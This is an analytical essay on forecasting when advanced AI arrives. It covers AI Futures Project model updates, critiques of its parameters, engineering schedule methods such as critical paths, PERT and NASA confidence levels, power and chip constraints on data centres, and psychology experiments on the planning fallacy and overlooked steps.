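Each author enters their own ranges, and the resulting distributions can be very wide. In December 2025, Lifland's final 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland said he and Kokotajlo differed on several parameters. He thought the biggest reason their adjustments outside the model differed was that they had different intuitions about how long coding agents would take.

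### The dates at each update

The milestones change from one update to the next, so only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable. The dates are medians and include each forecaster's adjustments to the model's output.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
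| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

With Lifland's parameters, the new model in December 2025 put the arrival of the superhuman coder about five years later than the more aggressive *AI 2027* model did. The AI Futures Project attributed about one year of the delay to revised parameters, two to a smaller effect of AI on research before full automation, one to slower projected growth in compute and staff, and one to including the computing power that experiments need. The two years for automation came from adding diminishing returns and from correcting the old model's interpolation of AI uplift between the present and full automation, which had a bug. Most of the five-year delay came from effects that the old model had omitted or mishandled, and only about 0.6 years came from new data, which showed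 80% time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

By April 2026 the evidence had shifted toward earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's new task set and the results of Claude Opus 4.6 and other new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this cut alone brings his date forward by about six months. His date moved about a year and a half earlier in total, so perhaps a third of the change came from his new view of what an Automated Coder would need.

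The August update changed the methods more than the dates. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before and that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to the original pace of 1 gives the 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI that Lifland and colleagues used in their update. They estimate that this acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that progress measured by other indicators had been running at about 75% of the scenario's pace.

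Staff would have to work far more than 1.7 times as fast to accelerate overall progress 1.7-fold, since part of progress comes from computing power. If research output depends on labour raised to the power 0.21, a plausible middle value, staff who worked 12 times as fast would raise output only about 1.7-fold. Software research would have to speed up by more than 1.7-fold, because training compute also contributes to overall progress and METR found no acceleration in it.

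The team then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extend the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
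| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

The February 2027 date is the most doubtful of these. It moved later when the team also required the simulated runs to show an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in typical runs that match only the November figure. Nearly all the methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own figures, so their rough agreement on 2027 mostly reflects one company's data.

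### A smaller model and one very sensitive parameter

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, Thomas Kwa tested how much of the AI Futures Model's detail was necessary. The larger model has 33 parameters and Kwa's has 8. It drops time horizons, treats coding and research taste as one skill, and assumes that AI never automates quite all of the work. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their effective labour rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f). At 50% automation the factor is 2, and at 99% it is 100. Research output is

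R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

where L is human labour, C is compute, and α and ζ set the returns to each. Software efficiency then grows by the same equation as in the larger model, and f rises along an S-shaped curve with the logarithm of effective compute.

Kwa's simulations give a median date of 2032 for AI being able to do 99% of research tasks, and a rough calculation from the middle of his ranges gives a similar date. At those values, AI could do about 37% of research tasks in January 2026, and reaching 99% requires effective compute to grow about two-million-fold. Software efficiency initially grows 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. If those rates held, AI would reach 99% in 5.7 years, in September 2031. The simulated median is somewhat later because growth in compute and staff slows after 2029 and software gains become harder to find.

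The most influential inputs are β and the amount of extra compute it takes to automate more tasks. Raising β to 0.9 gives a date of about 2034, and a date after 2036 requires pessimistic values for both inputs. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. His exception for a wall weakens this claim, because it includes the case where growth in compute and labour slows around 2030 and companies find nothing new to spend resources on.

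Kwa mainly criticizes the larger model for its sensitivity to one parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the one before. Kwa found that changing it could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The table shows why, using a simplified calculation that starts from a one-hour horizon, roughly the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, and assumes the first doubling takes four months. It lists the wait for the one-year horizon that Kokotajlo now requires and for the 125-year horizon in Lifland's notes from the December model.

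| Each doubling takes | One-year horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | 34 months |
| the same time | 44 months | 72 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 74 months | 181 months |

The 10% difference is too small to detect in a few years of noisy measurements, but it compounds over 11 to 18 doublings. The choice between one year and 125 years barely changes the forecast date if doublings speed up, but shifts it by nearly nine years if they slow down.

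Kokotajlo argues that growth in the time horizon will speed up because AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, so the horizon must become infinite. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's website, a reader who identified as a physicist disagreed, noting that chess programs are far better than any grandmaster but still can't solve infinitely long puzzles. The reader said an AI might likewise be superhuman at coding with a horizon of only a month. Another reader replied that an infinite horizon just means doing things people couldn't do in any amount of time, as people can do things that field mice never could. Kokotajlo accepted that a steady exponential with a lower threshold was also reasonable. With his other December parameters unchanged, a steady exponential moved the date from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 if he used the faster recent doubling time.

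The team came to share much of Kwa's concern. In August it listed the disagreement over accelerating horizons among the "huge weaknesses" of the time-horizon method and gave uplift more weight, partly because the uplift trend looks closer to a plain exponential.

### Agreement between methods

Kokotajlo took some confidence from the fact that the time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods agreed, because he had chosen their parameters without calculating the results. But one person's sense of how near the Automated Coder is could easily affect their estimates of the horizon, uplift and revenue it requires. Lifland had also seen the simplified uplift model's result before he set his own uplift parameters.

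Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. If three estimates each have an error with standard deviation σ, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation σ × √((1 + 2ρ)/3). This is 0.58σ if the errors are independent. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 0.93σ, so averaging the three methods is barely better than using one.

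The methods also shared data. All three used a model that assumed the Epoch Capabilities Index was growing by 15 points a year. Within three months, METR reported that progress at Anthropic, measured on the company's version of that index, was almost twice as fast as before. Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three authors', had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration of at least 1.7-fold by November. The agreement in August did not protect against an error in an assumption that all the methods shared.

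Kwa's date of 2032 provides little independent support either. He built his smaller model from the AI Futures Model in about 15 hours, taking the parameters from other timelines models and from asking around. He thought nobody could usefully test it on past data, because AI automated so little research before 2025. His result shows that much of the AI Futures Model's complexity makes little difference to the date, but both models could be wrong about the same things.

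### What a simulated interval covers

An 80% interval from a simulation contains the outcome 80% of the time only if the equations are right and the input ranges are calibrated. Uplift grows exponentially in all 27 combinations above. If its growth slows near full automation, all 27 dates are too early, and adding more combinations with the same growth assumption won't reveal the problem.

The November update filtered the model's runs to match METR's estimate. This is a sensible way to revise the inputs, but it assumes that the structure was right all along and keeps only a small, unusual fraction of the runs. A surprise should also reduce trust in the structure. Suppose a forecaster gave the model's structure an 80% chance of being sound, and thought that if it wasn't, an acceleration this large had a 30% chance instead of 4%. After seeing the acceleration, they should give the structure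 only a 35% chance:

0.8 × 0.04 / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.30) ≈ 0.35

The 80% and 30% are invented. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model's structure as well as its parameters, but reached no strong conclusions. They used the simpler extrapolations alongside the filtered model.

The surprise may be smaller than it looks. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, if the total speed-up was only 1.3-fold, the bottom of METR's range, and AI caused 80% of it, AI's contribution would be 1.24-fold, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year. In that case, a model that looks badly wrong when AI's contribution is put at 1.7-fold would not be unusually far off.

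The omissions that the team has identified affect its dates in both directions. The model assumes that progress in data keeps up with progress in algorithms, and Lifland of the AI Futures Project expects that modelling data separately would probably make the Automated Coder later. The model also leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which would speed up the stages after the Automated Coder. Before November, correcting errors in the *AI 2027* models had moved the date about five years later, but the older models' dates now look closer to the team's current view.

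The largest omission for anyone forecasting deployment may be the difference between benchmark tasks and ordinary work. Naam compared the forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. He found that from June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart implied. Outsiders can't make the same check for Anthropic, whose acceleration moved the forecasts to 2027, because it has not released comparably detailed data.

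## Schedule analysis from engineering projects

The AI Futures Model and similar models treat progress as a flow of research that rises until it crosses a threshold. Engineers who must commit to a completion date for a spacecraft or a hospital instead list the tasks, link the ones that depend on one another, and calculate when the last one will end. This is the most direct way to account for the steps between a working AI system and its deployment, but it leaves out the time needed for any step that nobody lists.

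### Task networks

The standard American guide to schedule analysis is the *Schedule Assessment Guide* (2015) from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Planners give every task a duration and list the tasks that must finish before it can start. The chain of dependent tasks with the longest total duration is the *critical path*, and its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish. A task off that path has *float*, the time it can slip without delaying the project.

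In GAO's example, a crew can install a house's underground sewer while other work proceeds on the foundations, and the sewer work has four days of float. The house is still on time if the sewer work runs three days late, but a six-day delay makes the house two days late. The tasks in the sewer chain share the float, so if the installation uses all four days, the inspection has none left.

How much a forgotten task delays a project depends on where it belongs in the network. If it takes d days and could run alongside the critical path with f days of float, it delays the finish by d − f days, or not at all if f is larger. If it belongs on the critical path, it delays the finish by all d days. A missing link between two tasks can cause as long a delay, because the plan then overlaps tasks that must run one after the other.

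Planners can find some of these mistakes by looking for implausibly large float. When GAO examined a schedule for air traffic software, 325 of the 481 remaining activities had more than 1,000 days of float, mostly because of how planners had tied them to a finish milestone with a fixed date. Simulation models and trend lines for AI have no task list to check this way.

### Three-point estimates

A plan with one duration per task gives one date. The Program Evaluation and Review Technique (PERT), which dates from the 1950s, adds uncertainty by asking for an optimistic duration a, a most likely duration m and a pessimistic duration b:

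expected duration = (a + 4m + b) / 6, standard deviation = (b − a) / 6

For seven finishing tasks in GAO's house, from hanging the drywall to tiling the bathroom, the most likely durations add up to 20 days. One crew doing them in turn would be expected to take 20.5 days. If the tasks vary independently, their variances add, which gives a standard deviation of about 1 day. PERT treats the total as a bell curve, so the crew has about a 31% chance of finishing in the planned 20 days. Most of these tasks can't finish much early but can easily finish late, so a plan made of most likely durations is usually too short.

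PERT does this sum only for the critical path, though another path might turn out to be the slowest. *Project schedule risk analysis*, from the Project Management Institute, advises against using PERT for risk analysis on any schedule with parallel paths, which nearly all real projects have. In 1966 *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* described a case in which PERT led a manager to think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. NASA dropped PERT in 1967 after concluding that the gain in accuracy did not justify the cost.

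### Prerequisites in parallel

The error that PERT makes where paths meet is called *merge bias*. Suppose a system needs three things before it can go into service, such as a data centre, a safety review and a licence, and each is 80% likely to be ready by a certain date. If they are independent, the chance that all three are ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. If they are fully correlated, so that all are late or all are on time, it is 80%. With a correlation of 0.5 between the underlying bell curves, it is about 61%. Three managers could therefore each truthfully report that they will probably be on time when the project has only slightly better than even odds.

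Large projects have far more than three paths. In 2011, GAO found 57 chains of work converging on the delivery of one Coast Guard ship. If each chain independently had a 99% chance of finishing on time, the ship would have a 56% chance of being on time. The project had 3,920 activities left and had listed one risk.

The same effect pushes dates later. If three parallel tasks each have a median duration of 6 months and a log standard deviation of 0.6, the median time to finish all three is nearly 10 months.

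Overlooking a prerequisite makes a release forecast too early, but the bias reverses when a milestone needs only one of several paths to succeed. If three AI companies each have an independent 40% chance of building a certain system by some date, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Shared causes of delay, such as a chip shortage, lower that figure towards 40%. A forecaster who studies only the likeliest company will therefore tend to predict the first success too late.

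### Steps in a row

Now suppose that three steps must follow one another, each with a median of 6 months and a log standard deviation of 0.6. The medians add up to 18 months, but the chance of finishing by then is only about 38%. A step can run 9 months over its median but can't finish more than 6 months under it, so overruns add more time than quick finishes save. Each step has a mean of 6 × e^0.18, or 7.2 months, and means can be added, unlike medians, so the mean total is 21.5 months. The total is less skewed than the individual steps, and its median is about 20 months.

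A fourth step of the same kind, which the planner has forgotten, has a larger effect:

| Stated confidence | Date from three steps | Correct date with four steps | True chance of meeting the three-step date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 months | 27 months | 17% |
| 70% | 24 months | 32 months | 36% |
| 80% | 27 months | 36 months | 50% |

The date that the planner called 50% likely was really about 17% likely, and the date called 80% likely was about 50% likely. Estimating the three known steps more carefully would not have helped, because those estimates were already correct.

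If the lengths of the three steps are correlated, because one cause such as an immature technology makes them all long or short together, the median falls back to 18 months but the 80% date rises from 27 months to about 30.

### What a 70% date means

For a whole network of tasks, planners use Monte Carlo simulation, drawing a duration for every task and recalculating the critical path in each run. The 70% date is when 70% of the simulated projects have finished. GAO adds the condition that this holds "given the schedule and the risks as they are known".

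The condition matters a good deal in GAO's house example. The schedule without any uncertainty finishes on February 10. GAO ran one simulation with three-point estimates for the tasks, and another with named risks, each with its own probability and its own effect on the tasks it touches:

| Method | Chance of finishing by February 10 | 50% date | 70% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-point estimates | 7% | February 25 | March 2 |
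| Named risks | 0.5% | March 31 | April 14 |

The two 70% dates for the same house are six weeks apart. Incomplete design, which GAO's planners rate as 80% likely, contributes most to the later date.

A simulation can also include work that happens only if something goes wrong. GAO assigns a 30% chance to a dispute between the owner and the builder over defects, which would add 40 working days. Adding this possibility to the three-point simulation moves the 80% date from early March to April 15. Forecasters could add a failed safety test to an AI model's release schedule in the same way, as a chance of extra rounds of repair and testing.

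NASA applies a stricter standard, the *joint confidence level*, which NASA (2012) defines as the probability that a project meets both its cost target and its schedule target. In a simulation, this is the share of runs that meet both targets. A 70% joint level therefore requires at least a 70% chance of meeting the schedule target. NASA requires the analysis for projects above $250 million when they finish preliminary design, and it normally budgets them at a 70% joint level and funds them at no less than 50%. Headquarters can hold the difference as a reserve.

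A schedule forecast can depend heavily on which tasks and risks it includes, as a Department of Veterans Affairs hospital in Las Vegas shows. The project's executive had listed 22 risks, and GAO found 11 more by interviewing 14 people who knew the project. GAO also found that the baseline schedule left out commissioning, the work of testing all the building's systems together. GAO's simulation gave a 50% chance of finishing by March 1, 2012, and less than a 1% chance of finishing by October 20, 2011. The department accepted the building on December 14, 2011, three and a half months after the contract date but earlier than in at least 90% of the simulated runs. GAO was right about the delay and probably too pessimistic about its length, though even with calibrated forecasts, one in every ten or twenty projects would finish this early relative to the forecast.

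### Confidence levels and NASA's record

NASA has used joint confidence levels since 2009, long enough to check them against results. NASA OIG's *Audit of NASA's Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015), by the agency's internal auditor, listed 22 projects that had been through the analysis. Twelve had not yet launched or entered service, and the list gives the date NASA then expected for each. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) reports the year each one did.

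Five of the twelve launched in the expected calendar year. The other seven, including the James Webb Space Telescope, the Space Launch System rocket and the Orion crew capsule, were two to four years late. If the dates had been independent 70% forecasts, the chance of five or fewer launching on time would be about 4%. The comparison is slightly unfair to NASA. Projects still unfinished in 2015 were more likely to be slow ones, NASA was already re-planning one of them, and the rocket, its ground systems and Orion depended on one another. Even so, the record suggests that NASA's 70% dates were too early for its largest and newest systems.

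Whether the policy improved forecasts is disputed. Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, compared 13 missions that had the analysis with 25 that did not. Prince measured how much longer each took, from final design to launch, than the project had estimated around its preliminary design review. The average overrun was 29.1% with the policy and 27.7% without it. With so few missions, that difference is uncertain by roughly 21 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a substantial reduction in overruns.

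*The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth* (Lang, Hunt and colleagues, 2018) reached the opposite conclusion, that the policy had reduced growth as intended. NASA's datasets disagree partly because they measure growth from different starting estimates. For one set of 13 missions, costs grew by an average of 4.5% over the agency's official commitments but by 20.4% over the projects' own estimates. The commitments include a reserve added by headquarters, which makes them easier to meet, so the lower figure is not evidence that engineers got better at predicting the work.

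NASA OIG thought the policy was helping, but it found significant weaknesses in the scheduling, risk assessment or cost estimates of five of the nine projects it studied closely. It also noted that the analysis can't fully account for "unknown/unknowns". One example is the radar satellite NISAR, which NASA and the Indian space agency launched in July 2025 instead of April, after a separate Indian mission failed and investigators had to make sure that the same fault would not affect NISAR's rocket.

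### Reference classes

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who studied errors of judgement, proposed a remedy in 1979 that doesn't need a complete list of steps. A planner who works from the details of one project takes an *inside view*, while a planner who starts from how long similar projects actually took takes an *outside view*. Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference-class forecasting. The planner chooses comparable finished projects, collects the ratio of actual to planned duration for each, and applies those ratios to the new plan. The ratios already reflect delays from anything the earlier planners forgot.

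NASA's missions are a usable reference class. Across the 38 missions in Prince's study, the median schedule overrun was 21%, the mean was 28% and the worst was 116%, and none took less time than planned. A new mission planned for 36 months would therefore take about 44 months with the median overrun and 78 with the worst.

Prince's comparison, which found no benefit from the joint confidence policy, is also a small test of the reference class. The 25 missions without the policy had a median overrun of 22%. Adding 22% to the plans of the other 13 would have been close, because their median overrun was 19%. A few of the 25 flew later than some of the 13, so this isn't strictly a prediction. Batselier and Vanhoucke's *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016) gives more direct support. It compared reference class forecasting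 with Monte Carlo simulation and other standard techniques on real projects, and found that reference classes gave the best forecasts of both cost and time.

The average overrun is a poor guide when a few projects go very badly. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011), Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27%. One in six projects went over budget by an average of 200% and over schedule by almost 70%. These projects contribute 33 percentage points to the overall average cost overrun, so the rest must have averaged about 8% under budget. Adding 27% to every budget would give most projects too much money and the worst ones far too little.

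NASA's delays are also concentrated in a few projects. GAO counts 14 years of delay across the 18 projects in its 2026 portfolio, and four projects account for nearly all of it. Twelve have no delay, but most of those have not reached their scheduled launch dates. Of the four that completed development during GAO's review, one was three months early and the others were 2.8 to 3.8 years late. A reference class should contain only finished projects, because unfinished ones make delays look rarer than they are.

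Even a very narrow reference class can leave a wide range of possible dates. NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, with original dates four months apart in 2017. SpaceX reached its milestone in November 2020. Boeing's is now scheduled for fall 2026, about nine years late.

### Power, chips and data centres

Advanced AI also depends on data centres, which companies use to train models and run them for customers. A data centre needs chips, memory, a building and electricity. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, lists delays in grid connections and shortages of advanced chip packaging, memory chips and power equipment as limits on growth. The agency expects the shortages to last for years, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

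These inputs take very different lengths of time. The Italian magazine Panorama reports in *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio* that a data centre takes two to three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation about twice as long. Large transformers, which once took 6 to 12 months to arrive, now take 24 to 48. Suppose a company starts all three at once, and the building takes 30 months, the line or substation 60 and the transformers 36. The line or substation is the critical path, and the building has 30 months of float, so finishing the building a year sooner would not let the data centre open any earlier. Panorama reports that some finished data centres are already idle while they wait for power.

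The length of that critical path is uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026), also reporting on the outlook, reports that transmission works can take three to five times as long as power plants, which take one to five years. Panorama's shorter figure may describe a single line, since Panorama gives 10 to 15 years for plans to expand a whole grid. Companies can avoid the wait by generating power on site, which removes the grid connection from the schedule network. In the example, the 36-month transformer order then becomes the critical path if the site still needs a transformer. However, the turbines for on-site power are also scarce.

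Merge bias applies here too. If the grid connection, chip packaging, memory and power equipment each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all four are ready on time is 41% if they are independent. They probably aren't, because the same surge in demand is causing all the shortages, so the true figure lies between 41% and 80%.

The agency tracks 93 large AI sites whose capacity grew about tenfold in 24 months, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should reach about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. The builders of the sites behind that growth had secured power and equipment earlier, and later sites have to join longer queues. A trend line would miss most of this effect and put the total at 50 gigawatts in about 11 months, or August 2027. In Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas, planned capacity far exceeds the peak demand that the grids can now support, and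 the agency expects that some of it will never be built.

But shortages may delay AI capability only modestly. In Thomas Kwa's simple model, at constant growth rates, AI can do 99% of research tasks after about 5.7 years. If shortages cut the growth in computing power from 2.6-fold a year to 2-fold, this takes 6.3 years, about eight months longer. That is a low estimate, because companies with less computing power would also run fewer experiments and improve their software more slowly. A shortage would probably delay wide use more than capability, because each additional user needs computing power.

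### Is there a reference class for advanced AI?

Forecasters can compare a planned data centre with finished ones, because companies have built many from plans with dates. They can do the same for model releases, since companies have made dozens and the delays between finishing a model and releasing it are on record. Artificial general intelligence has no finished examples. Past predictions of human-level AI, such as Moravec's for 2010, are a poor substitute. Every one that has come due has failed, but that will be true until such a system arrives, so the failures give little help in estimating when it will.

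Novelty alone doesn't rule out a reference class. NASA's missions mostly involve one-off machines, yet the median overrun was much the same in both of Prince's groups. Those missions all had a plan, however, and NASA sets a baseline only after preliminary design. In GAO's review, 17 of the 36 major projects were too early to have one. An overrun ratio applies only to a planned duration. A forecast of AGI from a trend or a survey doesn't include one, because nobody knows the remaining tasks, so there is no sound reason to add 21% or 28% to it.

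The errors also differ in direction. None of Prince's missions finished ahead of its plan, while forecasters of AI capability have recently had to move their dates both later and earlier. Adding a standard overrun to the AI Futures Project's August dates would have moved them away from its November estimates. The case for adding an overrun is much stronger once a working system exists and its developer still has to test it, secure computing power and get permission to release it, because people have often planned similar work and finished it late.

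## Experiments on forgotten steps and optimistic plans

NASA's missions finished late, but it's unclear from their overruns how much of the delay came from steps nobody had listed. Psychologists can measure this more directly in experiments by deleting items from a list and seeing how much people allow for the missing ones, or by asking people for a completion date and recording when they finish.

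### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. Their tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. All participants read in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

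Someone who allowed properly for the missing branches would have moved their whole share into "all other problems". The same researchers gave the averages in a later paper, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), *Facts vs. Fears*:

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | First pruned tree (29) | Second pruned tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
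| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other" | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

People who saw a pruned tree gave "all other problems" about a third of the share it should have had, and spread most of the missing share over the branches they could see.

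Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience also underestimated the omitted problems, though by less than the students. Those who saw the first pruned tree gave 21.5% to "all other problems", while the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree implied 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues called the experts almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems harsh, since the mechanics gave about half of the correct share and the students gave 30% of it. But the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, so the difference could be luck.

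In a second experiment, which matters more for forecasting, people who saw a pruned tree also judged a starting failure, from any cause, to be less likely than people who saw the full tree did. Similarly, a forecaster who overlooks some of the reasons a release could slip will probably think a delay less likely.

### Explanations of the effect

Sixteen years later, psychologists still disagreed about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations by varying how credible the cover story was and, separately, by having people think up causes of the fault. The first is availability, meaning people can't bring the missing causes to mind. The second is ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to, which leads people to file some of the missing causes under the branches they can see. The third is credibility, meaning people trust whoever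 drew the tree to have included everything important.

The 1978 results suggest that some of these explanations are incomplete. Ambiguity could lead people to assign causes to different branches, but it wouldn't make the failure itself seem rarer. Credibility is hard to reconcile with instructions that called the list incomplete. Availability fits best, and it would also explain why mechanics, who know more causes, made a smaller error. It is also the most worrying explanation for forecasters, who usually write their own lists and so have nobody else's authority to defer to.

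Tversky and another psychologist, Derek Koehler, gave a more general account in *Support Theory* (1994). On their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some degree of support, s, which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

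Spelling out what A includes, or "unpacking" it, generally raises A's support and therefore its judged probability. Unpacking B lowers the judged probability of A.

Suppose that "the release will slip" and "the release will be on time" each have a support of 1, so the forecaster gives a 50% chance of a slip. Someone then replaces the first description with "the release will slip because of a failed safety test, a chip shortage, a government order or anything else". The four parts have supports of 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8. The judged chance of a slip rises to 64%, although nothing about the release has changed.

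The fault-tree averages allow a rough check of the theory. If removing branches leaves the support of the others unchanged, the remaining branches should all grow by the same factor. In the first pruned tree, the factors were nearly the same, at 1.5 to 1.6. In the second, they varied more, from 1.4 to 2.4. After correcting for this growth, "all other problems" had about 19% of the support that its contents had when people could see them listed. This was true for both groups of students, while the figure for the mechanics was about 35%.

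### Missing steps and missing routes

As in engineering schedules, a forgotten step makes a date too early and a forgotten alternative makes it too late. For a step that somebody must still complete, the exact relation is

P(done by date t) = P(listed steps done by t) × P(missing step done by t, given that the listed steps are)

The second factor can't be more than 1, so leaving it out can only raise the probability.

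If the missing item is another way to reach the same milestone, then

P(done by date t) = P(listed route works by t) + P(it doesn't) × P(another route works by t, given that it doesn't)

The extra term can't be negative, so leaving it out can only lower the probability.

One forecast can contain both errors. Suppose a forecaster gives a company a 50% chance of releasing some kind of system by a deadline, but forgets that it needs a licence, which has an 80% chance of arriving in time. The company's true chance is 50% × 80%, or 40%. The forecaster also forgot a rival, which has a 30% chance of releasing such a system by the deadline if the first company doesn't. The true chance that either company releases one is 40% + 60% × 30%, or 58%, so the 50% forecast was too low even though it left out a required step.

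### Plans and finishing times

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses to predict when they would hand them in. The students also predicted the dates if everything went as well as it possibly could and as badly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived.

| Forecast | Average days | Students who finished in that time |
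|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

The average thesis took 64% longer than the student's best guess, not counting four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. Their best guesses were much nearer to the best case than to the worst, as if they had planned for things to go well and then added a little time. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Planning Fallacy* cites another study in which realistic and best-case forecasts were indistinguishable.

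Students who expected to take longer on their theses generally did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. As a group, though, their predicted dates were too early.

Buehler and colleagues had students say their thoughts aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. About 71% of the recorded thoughts were plans for the work, while only 7% were about how earlier projects had gone and 3% were about possible problems. When asked to recall a project that had finished late, the students gave more temporary and specific causes for their own lateness than for a friend's. Explaining delays this way makes it easy to treat each one as a one-off.

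But forgotten steps in the task itself explain little of this lateness. In another of the experiments, students had to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Those given a week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those given two weeks finished after 9.1, so the deadline affected when they finished far more than the amount of work did. Their plans left out everything else they had to do. AI companies have competing work too, and a finished model can wait for staff or computing capacity even if its release plan lists every step correctly.

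The tutorial experiment also tested a remedy. One group made predictions with no help. Another first described how close to the deadline they usually finished such assignments. A third did that and then wrote a scenario, based on their past experience, in which they finished this assignment at their usual time.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished in time | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
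| No help | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled the past | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Connected the past to this task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

Recalling the past made almost no difference on its own. Connecting the past to the task removed the bias but left the typical error as large as before, because the predictions were now too late about as often as too early. Adding time to a set of forecasts can therefore correct their average without making any single forecast more reliable.

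Most AI forecasters are predicting when other people will finish their work. In the last of the 1994 experiments, observers who predicted when other students would finish made the opposite error, giving dates that were too late, and paid more attention to past experience. The planning fallacy is therefore a better reason to doubt a company's dates for its own releases than to doubt an outsider's. The heads of the leading AI companies give much earlier dates than the LEAP panel, as we would expect from the fallacy, but this could also be because they see unreleased systems and have products to sell.

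### Does listing the steps help?

Asking people to list the steps in a task looks like an obvious remedy for forgetting them. In 2004, the psychologists Kruger and Evans tested this by asking some people how many days their Christmas shopping would take, and asking others the same question after they had listed everyone they planned to buy for. The people who made lists gave longer estimates. According to *Prof. Justin Kruger's research on punctuality is cited*, a notice from his university, NYU Stern, breaking a task into parts made guesses much more accurate for three more tasks (getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing a meal).

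Later experiments found that the effect depends on which steps are on the list. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas adapted two of Kruger and Evans's tasks but named the parts for participants instead of asking them to list the parts.

| Task | Part named in the question | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting a document | none | 8.5 minutes |
| | italics and bold (quick) | 6.2 minutes |
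| | special phonetic characters (slow) | 12.7 minutes |
| Getting ready for a date | none | 58 minutes |
| | taking off jogging clothes (at the start) | 74 minutes |
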